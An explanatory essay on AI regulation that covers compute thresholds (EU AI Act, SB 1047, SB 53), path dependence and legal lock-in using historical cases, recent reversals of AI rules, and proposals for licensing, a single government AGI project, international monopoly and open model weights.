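Agencies find it hard to give up a measure that no longer works. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which other countries might use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined them by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. Ordinary computers kept overtaking it, so the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 took it to 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 limit.

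By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine's speed could have worked. The government still kept this measure until 2006.

### What a compute threshold counts

Some AI laws use a similar measure called a *compute threshold*. This is a legal cut-off based on the total number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer's computers perform to train a model, however fast the computers are.

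Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds. One chip running at full speed for a week therefore performs

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

A developer would need about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed for ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Chips do not always run at full speed, and if they averaged 40% of full speed, the developer would need about 13,000.

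Another method starts from the model itself. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under 10^25. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper, recommend that developers report both estimates. A large gap between them might reveal an error or a false report.

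The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose the figure to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. No developer had officially reported a model that large by July 2024, and the order was meant to alert the government to the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run would cost about $7 million at the EU's threshold and $70 million at the American one.

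### Why the proxy has weakened

Compute is an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, a model that predicts better usually has more abilities, and a model with more abilities can usually do more harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these relationships is exact.

One reason training compute becomes a worse proxy for how advanced a model is over time is that computing gets cheaper. The computing power a dollar buys has reportedly doubled about every 2.1 years for the chips used in AI. If that continues, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $10 million in 2030. Many smaller developers would then cross the compute threshold with models that nobody considers advanced any more.

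Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers can get the same ability from less compute, and capable models can then fall below the threshold. Training a basic model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. A fixed threshold therefore tends to cover more ordinary models over time while also missing more capable ones. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but also more of the small, capable ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

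*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a compute threshold set at the frontier would be one-sixteenth of the frontier level two years later.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one and gains much of its ability with far less training. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should also count the compute that went into the large model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer that distils a competitor's model, rather than its own, may not know that figure.

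In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such a model reliably does better on many tasks when it runs for longer before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold based only on training compute does not account for the ability a model gains from computation during use.

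In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. Ansari compares the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

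Even the total compute used in training is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when training ends. Two American states could answer these questions differently, so a model might be subject to the law in one but not the other.

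### California's $100 million test

California legislators tried to improve on a compute threshold by adding a cost threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to avoid them. If a developer's failure to do so had led to such a harm, the state's attorney general could have sought damages.

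Critics objected that the threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. Legislators therefore added a requirement that the training compute also cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

As the price of computing fell, the cost test would have kept small developers exempt, which would have made the bill less over-inclusive. But it would also have exempted larger and larger models, which would have made the bill more under-inclusive. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Once the price of computing had halved, the same sum would have bought 2.9 × 10^26, and the bill would have exempted every model trained with less than that.

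Critics of cost tests often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model competed with leading American ones when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was below the EU's threshold and would have been well below both of SB 1047's.

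The usual reply, that one training run accounts for only part of what a model costs, doesn't fix the problem with SB 1047's test. The test looked only at the cost of training compute, so it would have missed V3 however much DeepSeek had spent on research beforehand. The reply is a good answer to people who think anyone with a few million dollars can build a frontier model. DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and experiments, and Heim and Koessler's estimates also exclude staff and any computing outside the final run.

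### The EU's late chapter on general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal classified AI systems by whether their risks were unacceptable, high or limited, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. This approach suits a program that only ranks job applicants, since a regulator can assess how well it ranks them and whom it treats unfairly. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can rank applicants, write children's stories and check computer code.

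The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act before it became law in 2024. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a model has no single purpose for regulators to test it against. Rules that apply to the model as a whole therefore tend to rely on technical properties, such as compute, instead.

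China's regulators had to act again even sooner. They issued rules for "deep synthesis" services on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, describes how these rules quickly proved inadequate and how China brought in new ones for "generative AI" in August 2023. The first rules did not prevent China from adopting new ones within nine months.

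Some definitions in the EU's Act are easier to update than others. Changing what counts as a "general-purpose AI model" takes new legislation. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses none.

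Guidelines are the easiest to change. In a draft from early 2025, the European Commission treated 10^22 operations as a sign that a model was general-purpose. By July it had raised the figure to 10^23. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A regulator with the power to change a threshold may still leave it alone. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably posed no such risk. They also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), although an amendment that month postponed other duties under the Act. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict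 access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The table shows where the main thresholds stand.

| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 operations | In use, not binding |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | In force |
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
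| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53, a transparency law | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk but still consider it the best initial filter available. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning how the model works. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to its dangers, but they are expensive, and nobody can run them before the model exists.

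Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold to decide which models to evaluate, and mostly use the evaluation results to decide which safeguards to require. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for an unnecessary evaluation and can then relax any precautions. Regulators need another way to find dangerous models that fall below it, such as the Commission's power to classify models individually.

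This defence is much weaker when the threshold determines what is legal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations and the two most permissive at 10^27, a thousand times higher. Training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal under the strictest proposal. Under the two most permissive, its training compute would be too low to require even a licence or monitoring.

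A prohibition also gives developers more reason to try to get around the definition. European rules on genetically modified crops apply to plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Wang and colleagues describe how seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues would use technical proxies only for severe and plausible harms that rules about the uses of AI cannot practically prevent, and only if the benefits outweigh the damage.

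### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a different proxy for a law on frontier AI, which would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

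A company would remain subject to the law if it switched from longer training runs to models that use more computing power to answer each question. Regulators would not have to decide whether a failed run counts towards a model's total training compute. They could also look at risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as the theft of a company's research secrets or an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

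Spending is still a proxy and can also fail. Companies might move research into affiliates or classify it as ordinary computing costs, so legislators would need to define AI research carefully. A more serious problem would arise if algorithms improved so much that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply. The law would then miss the developer that most needed regulating, while still covering large companies whose models might be no more dangerous.

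California's SB 53 uses compute to define a frontier model, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and still avoid those duties. New York will use the same revenue figure from January 2027.

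## How a rule or a way of building AI becomes hard to change

When a rule's proxy stops working, the harm is limited if the government can replace the rule within a year, as the US Commerce Department did after Nvidia modified its chips. The second premise of the argument for caution is that bold interventions tend to be harder to undo. People who make this claim often speak of "lock-in", but they use the term for three different things.

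*Legal lock-in* means a law stays in force because repealing it takes more agreement than its opponents can gather. Under the US Constitution, for example, no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. *Technical lock-in* means people keep using a design because so much else depends on it, as trains depend on the width of the track. *Lock-in of power* means a group can use its power to stop anyone from taking that power away. A ruling party might do this by appointing the judges who hear complaints about elections.

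A rule can become harder to change in steps, each leading to the next. Suppose a law requires developers to put every frontier model through a test that works only on models that stop learning after training. Developers then have a reason to keep building such models, even if another design would be safer, and their tools and staff come to fit that design. The few companies that build these models best grow rich and spend some of the money defending the law. But the sequence could stop at any step. If each of its three steps has an even chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence is one in eight.

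In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson warns that early regulation may lock in early designs and entrench established firms. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. The law therefore removed some competition for the largest platforms, though it is too early to tell whether those platforms will defend the law.

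### Arthur's adoption model

Early choices can determine later ones even when everybody behaves sensibly. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how, using a model in which people choose, one after another, between two technologies. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, just as engines become more reliable when their makers learn from the ones already running. Nobody owns or promotes either technology, and people consider only how much each would benefit them when they choose.

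The table uses Arthur's payoffs for the first 100 adopters, in groups of ten. The last two columns give the total payoff adopters so far would have received if they had all chosen the same technology.

| Adopters | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Total if all choose A | Total if all choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 40 |
| 11–20 | 11 | 7 | 210 | 110 |
| 21–30 | 12 | 10 | 330 | 210 |
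| 31–40 | 13 | 13 | 460 | 340 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 16 | 600 | 500 |
| 51–60 | 15 | 19 | 750 | 690 |
| 61–70 | 16 | 22 | 910 | 910 |
| 71–80 | 17 | 25 | 1,080 | 1,160 |
| 81–90 | 18 | 28 | 1,260 | 1,440 |
| 91–100 | 19 | 31 | 1,450 | 1,750 |

The first adopter would get 10 units from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. The eleventh would get 11 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has tried B. The gap widens as more people choose A, so all 100 people choose it and receive 1,450 units between them. They would have received 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

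A government that knew the whole table could prevent this cheaply at the start. To match what A offers, it would have to pay the first ten adopters of B 6 units each and the next ten 3 units each, or 90 units in total. A and B would be equally good for the ten after them, so a small extra payment would lead them to choose B. After that, people would choose B without being paid.

Suppose the government waits until 50 people have chosen A. The next adopter can now get 15 units from A, so the government would have to pay 260 units before B could compete. It would also be too late for the change to be worthwhile, because the last 50 adopters would receive 850 units from A but only 500 from B, which would still be immature. The group is stuck with a technology that may have been the worse choice from the outset, and leaving it would make them even poorer unless many more adopters were expected.

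A always wins in this example, but when people have different tastes, chance affects which technology wins. In another version of the model, half the adopters get 2 units more from A and the other half get 2 units more from B, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first people choose the technology they prefer, so each one's share depends on who happens to arrive. But once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and nobody chooses B again.

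*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) compares this to an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road could determine which side everyone ends up driving on. That side need not be the better one, and a small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch.

Railway gauge has a similar history. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, the engineer George Stephenson took the standard width from a coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had proposed a track more than nine inches wider. Most engineers since then have favoured a wider gauge, but new railways nearly always had to connect with old ones.

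### How the light-water reactor came to dominate

Governments can themselves give a technology its early advantage. The best-known history of this kind is the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 account of nuclear power. In the 1950s, engineers had several ways to build a reactor. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the particles that keep the reaction going. Canada was developing a reactor that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France favoured gas cooling and graphite.

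The US Navy chose light water for its submarine reactors, which had to be compact. Because of the Cold War, the American government then wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear energy quickly, and adapting a naval design was faster than comparing the alternatives. The first large civilian plant in the United States opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but every plant gave engineers more experience with the design. In 1969, France abandoned its own reactor design and switched to light water. Most of the world's power reactors now use light water.

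The Navy and the manufacturers paid for the reactors that correspond to the first adoptions in Arthur's table. In Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, accumulated experience then made light water the rational choice for each new reactor. Cowan thought there were scientific and engineering reasons to believe that another design might have turned out better with the same amount of development.

Nobody can check this last claim, since no other design received as much development. Canada also kept building heavy-water reactors, so a determined government could keep using a different design. Still, a choice made for a submarine shaped civilian power stations for decades. A government that wanted powerful AI quickly for military reasons might likewise put most of its money into whichever design was furthest along, and safety researchers would then have to work with that design.

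In nuclear energy, too, a technical choice and a distribution of power may support each other. Cox et al. (2016) argue that Britain's commitment to civil nuclear power is hard to understand without its aim of staying able to build and run nuclear submarines. They call the arrangement a "deep incumbency complex" and stress that it requires no conspiracy, because many organisations each have their own reason to keep nuclear skills alive. Together, these organisations can outlast a change of energy policy. Cox et al. also say that British writing on energy policy does not document the link at all, which makes their explanation hard to confirm.

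### The objection that lasting mistakes are rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis consider stories like these much weaker than they appear. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that past choices limit present ones. Sometimes this does no harm, because the path was as good as any other. Sometimes people later regret the path but could not have known better when they chose it. Neither case is a failure that anyone could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt only "remediable" lock-in, in which people knew of a feasible improvement and did not make it.

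They argue that such an improvement is a business opportunity. If someone owned technology B in Arthur's table, that person could give the first twenty adopters a discount worth 90 units and recover the money from later ones. Buyers also look ahead, as newly-weds do when they buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town. The trap in the table also occurs only if the technology that starts out worse improves faster, which is unusual.

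Their main example is home video. Sony's Betamax went on sale two years before the rival VHS system reached American shops. Product tests found no consistent difference in picture quality between the two, although people often say that Betamax was the better product and lost by bad luck. VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a film or a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States by more than two to one.

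The evidence is also weak for the familiar claim that the standard QWERTY keyboard survives even though typists would be far faster on the layout August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. A US Navy study seemed to prove that his layout was much faster, but Dvorak himself supervised it. Other research puts the advantage at between 2% and 6%, though the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10%. Even a 10% gain would not clearly repay the cost of retraining everyone.

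Puffert replies that remediable mistakes were never the main point. When a technology is new, nobody knows the payoffs in advance. Adopters may lock themselves into technology A because everyone wrongly expects it to stay ahead, and the harm is the same even though the mistake was honest. This reply matters for AI because the first premise of the argument for caution is that legislators do not know the payoffs of their choices, so a legislature can do lasting harm even when it takes into account everything it knows.

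Puffert's strongest example of waste involves a law that affected Britain's railways, which until the middle of the twentieth century carried coal in wagons much smaller than those of other countries. Mines owned many of the wagons, and regulations written to protect the owners required railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay high compensation. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by 56%. Another historian defended the small wagons as a way to make small deliveries cheaply, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. No railway could gain much by acting alone, since the savings would come only after most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

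The regulation had been reasonable in the nineteenth century, when railways might have exploited the mines. But it stayed locked in long after its purpose had faded, and this locked in a technology as well. Whether this counts as a remediable mistake depends on what it would have cost to change the regulation earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

Liebowitz and Margolis limit their argument to markets. In a later article hosted by FindLaw, they concede that a politician who improves a law cannot sell the improvement as an inventor can sell a better machine. They are therefore "less sanguine" about law that grows out of earlier law. In one reassuring case they cite, American states passed statutes for limited liability companies, a popular form of small business, and the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

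This concession is awkward for Dickinson, who would leave most new technology to the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. Judges who follow precedent also decide in sequence, so an early ruling on who is liable for an AI system's mistakes could shape hundreds of later ones. A legislature can at least overturn such rulings all at once.

### Why laws persist

A law's age alone is poor evidence of lock-in. The idea of path dependence is easy to overuse, and Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that the term has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns.

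Close referendums offer a better test because proposals that narrowly pass should otherwise be much like those that narrowly fail. Across more than 800 state policies put to US voters since 1900, passing a close referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force twenty, forty or even a hundred years later by over 40 percentage points. If a proposal that narrowly failed had a 30% chance of being law forty years later, one that narrowly passed would have a chance of more than 70%, despite having almost the same support. Laws passed by Congress and referendums in other countries show similar persistence.

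The figure includes both laws that people tried and failed to repeal and laws that everyone forgot about. Persistence was also weaker for proposals that received more news coverage. A law that decided who could train frontier models would almost certainly draw attention, so it might be easier to change than an ordinary state law.

Laws are hard to change partly because a repeal has to clear the same obstacles as a new law. Political scientists call the places where someone can stop a proposal *veto points*. In the United States, a bill must normally pass the House of Representatives, win 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and get the president's signature, so a statute can survive even when 59 senators want to repeal it.

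A law also becomes harder to change as people adapt to it. Suppose a licensing law makes an AI company spend €50 million on a secure testing system and €5 million a year to run it. Before the vote, defeating the law would save the company €100 million over ten years. Once the company has built the system, repeal would save it only the running costs, which come to €50 million over ten years. If the licence also keeps out a competitor that would take €8 million of its profits each year, keeping the law would leave the company €30 million better off over that time. The company could then sensibly lobby against repeal, even if it had lobbied against the law.

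Other people come to depend on a law too. Farmers grow crops and distillers build plants because of the US biofuel mandate, and they have more to lose from its repeal than they had to gain before it existed. An agency built around a law has staff, expertise and a budget to protect. Agencies can also be slow to revise their own rules. Dickinson describes how decades of added procedure and the risk of lawsuits have discouraged American regulators from updating their rules, which lawyers call ossification. Regulators then rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are easier to change but harder for voters and courts to scrutinise.

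### The AI rules that governments reversed

Recent AI rules have been much easier to undo than this account suggests. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in which President Biden had set a reporting threshold for large training runs.

A week before Biden left office, his administration had also issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI chips. It would have let about eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the strictest controls on countries such as China. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

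The European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

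These cases are evidence against a general claim that AI rules are hard to undo. The European case is the strongest, because Kolt and colleagues had expected the AI Act to be difficult to amend. The EU's institutions took more than three years to agree on the original law, but only about eight months to change its timetable.

However, the reversals all came early. The executive order had lasted less than fifteen months, and nobody yet had to comply with the diffusion rule or the European duties that the amendment postponed. Few companies had built a business around any of them, and no large agency depended on them, so the usual reasons for a law to persist barely applied yet. The referendum evidence covers policies over decades, and no AI rule is old enough for a comparable test.

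Some AI rules have also survived. The October 2022 controls on chips for China were executive rules as well, but Trump kept them when he returned to office. The institute that Biden's Commerce Department created to test AI models continued under a new name. In Europe, the amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule.

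### When a rule is too easy to undo

A rule can fail because companies expect it to disappear. Suppose preparing for a new duty costs a company €10 million, and being unprepared on the day it applies would cost €20 million in fines and lost sales. If the company thinks there is only a 40% chance that the duty will apply on time, it expects to lose €8 million by waiting, which is less than the cost of preparing. If enough companies reason this way, the industry will still be unprepared as the deadline approaches, which makes postponement look more reasonable. Companies that had prepared for the EU's original deadline spent their money earlier than they needed to.

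Fragile rules also provide little evidence about their effects. Nobody learned how the diffusion rule would have affected the spread of AI, because it never applied. The third premise of the argument for caution is that governments will know more later, but they learn little from a rule if they cancel it before anyone has to comply.

So far, federal AI policy in the United States has shown more signs of being too easy to undo than of being too hard to change. This weakens the case against trying an executive rule, since a mistaken one would probably not last, but it weakens the case against bold interventions in general much less. Of the measures that the two governments reversed, the diffusion rule came closest to a bold intervention, because access to chips largely determines who can train a leading model. Advocates of a permanent licence or a global cap on training would choose a more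 durable instrument so that the next president couldn't easily revoke it.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What tends to keep it in place |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president alone | Offices and programmes it has created |
| US agency rule | The agency, usually after public consultation | Procedure, lawsuits and companies that have already complied |
| US statute | Both houses of Congress and, normally, the president | Veto points, beneficiaries and an agency |
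| EU regulation | Parliament and a large majority of member states, after a Commission proposal | The need for agreement among many governments |
| Treaty | One party can usually leave, but changing the terms takes wider agreement | Fear that other countries will leave too |
| State monopoly | The legislature, if private firms can re-enter the field | The state holds the equipment and expertise |

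Unlike most rules, a treaty can be easier to leave than to correct. The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice, but rewriting it would have required Russia's agreement. A treaty that capped the compute used to train AI might therefore collapse before its members could agree on how to update an outdated cap.

A state monopoly, such as a single government project to build advanced AI, would be harder to reverse than an ordinary law. Congress could repeal a licensing requirement and the licensed companies would still be in business, but before ending a monopoly it would need private firms with the staff, data centres and knowledge to take over. Britain nationalised its railways in 1948 and did not return them to private companies until the 1990s.

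## Rules that fix who develops AI, for what purposes and how

Licensing requirements and state monopolies determine who may build advanced AI. Other proposals restrict what people may use AI for, or which kinds of system they may build. Some bills do several of these at once, and a legislature could be right about one part and wrong about another.

### Licensing frontier developers

Most laws punish a company after it has caused harm. This is a weak deterrent if the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the public $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners can lose only the $50 billion, so their own expected loss is $500 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removes the danger would be well worth it for the public, but the owners would lose money by buying it. A government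 that has to approve the developer beforehand can insist on the safeguard.

The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, pointed out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He fears that a licensing board would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Large companies would have strong reasons to try to influence it, and newcomers would need its permission to compete with them.

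If a licensing board gave in to the companies and approved everyone, the danger would stay about the same, though there would be more paperwork. Licensing would do harm overall if the board let careless incumbents carry on while keeping out more careful newcomers. It could also do harm if people trusted licensed models so much that they stopped checking them. But if licensing left fewer competitors, they might race less recklessly, as they do in one of the race models.

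Licensing can be harder for a government to end when licences are worth a lot to their holders. New York capped its number of taxis in 1937 and let owners sell their permits, called medallions. By 2014 a medallion could cost more than $1 million, and many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy one. The city could not issue enough new medallions to meet demand without wiping out these drivers' savings. Companies such as Uber then got around the cap, and many of the drivers went bankrupt anyway. Holders of AI licences would have much less to lose from the end of licensing if every applicant who met a published standard could get a licence, nobody could sell one, and each expired after three years.

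Some proposals come close to licensing without using the word. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

### A single government project

According to the text on congress.wiki, Hawley's bill would also require the energy secretary to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

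Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build advanced AI. He argued that start-ups could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence would matter too much militarily for the government to leave it to them. He also trusted a military chain of command, checked by courts and Congress, more than he trusted the head of a private company. He expected the existing companies to take part, much as defence contractors build aircraft for the air force.

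Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, examined whether Western AGI efforts should be merged in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They found it very unclear whether a merger would help or harm. A single project would end the race among Western companies but might make China race harder. They tentatively judged a merger a bad idea because it would concentrate so much power, and they thought making either arrangement safer would be more useful than pushing for one of them.

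Combining AI companies into a single project would also not necessarily make their models safer from spies. If five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to spies in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single project with a 30% chance would be less likely to have a theft. But spies would probably try harder to get into it, and if it had combined the best staff and chips of all five companies, a stolen model would be more powerful. The five companies' risks are also unlikely to be independent. If an attack would work on either all of them or none, the chance of any theft is only 10%, which is lower than the single project's 30%.

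Replacing competing domestic AI developers with a single project is most attractive if those developers are reckless and the project's director will answer to elected officials. If the director can use the AI system to escape that oversight, the project could do more harm than the race it replaced, and there may be no other developer strong enough to resist.

Congress has undone a monopoly of this kind before, though slowly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government control of nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons. It could divide the technology this way because power stations and bombs are separate devices. An AI monopoly might be much harder to divide, since the same model could both design medicines and plan cyberattacks.

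### An international monopoly

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, ask which arrangements could restrain governments' military use of AI. They identify four that might work, each with a serious drawback.

The most familiar model for such rules is a non-proliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons, in which most states agree not to acquire a technology and those that have it accept rules about its use. It is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. It would be less reliable for AI, because people can copy software and carry it on ordinary devices, whereas only specialists handle nuclear material.

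States could instead agree to limit AI development and let inspectors check. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Inspection can also make a cyberweapon less useful, because its value depends mainly on the other side not knowing about it. Conventional weapons barely have this problem, since an inspector can count shells without weakening them.

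Under an international monopoly, one organisation would control the most advanced AI. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think this would require less invasive monitoring than limits on every country's research, but could reduce national sovereignty. The monitoring claim is plausible, since inspectors would mainly have to check whether anyone else was running a very large AI project, and could pay less attention to how each country's laboratories worked. The fourth possibility, which requires no agreement, is that one country gains a large enough lead to dominate everyone else.

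In the 1940s, many people favored an international monopoly on nuclear technology. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted it to destroy the bombs first, and the plan failed. Countries negotiating over AI would face a similar dispute about when the leading country should hand over its models.

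If a monopoly did come into being, one government or faction could take it over and do great harm. The monopoly could also fail if members secretly kept their own projects going because they expected others to, since everyone would then know less about their rivals than before. The danger would be greatest when the monopoly was dissolved, because the members would have to decide who got the models, and each would fear that another would get the best ones.

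Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of non-proliferation, inspection or monopoly is most feasible, and look for steps that would be worth taking under any of them. AI could be easier to control because the supply chain for its inputs has a few chokepoints and because its production may become concentrated in a few organisations. Howard worries about that same concentration.

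### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can train the model further or run it without its developer's safeguards. Some developers publish the weights, while others let customers use a model only through a website or an app.

Howard argues against restricting access to general-purpose models. Like computers and pens, these models can serve any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that they will do no harm. A government that insists on safe models must therefore keep the weights from the public and let people use only a narrow service. But staff at the companies that hold the weights can use the full model, change it, and have it help build the next one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. People who want power will then try to buy their way into those companies or steal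 the weights. Howard thinks this imbalance could destroy a free society, and that regulations which create it "may turn out to be impossible to undo".

He would prefer wide access to the best models, because most people are not criminals, and experts in computer security and biological weapons could use the models to find and counter threats. He points to the open-source software that runs much of the internet as a sign that this can work.

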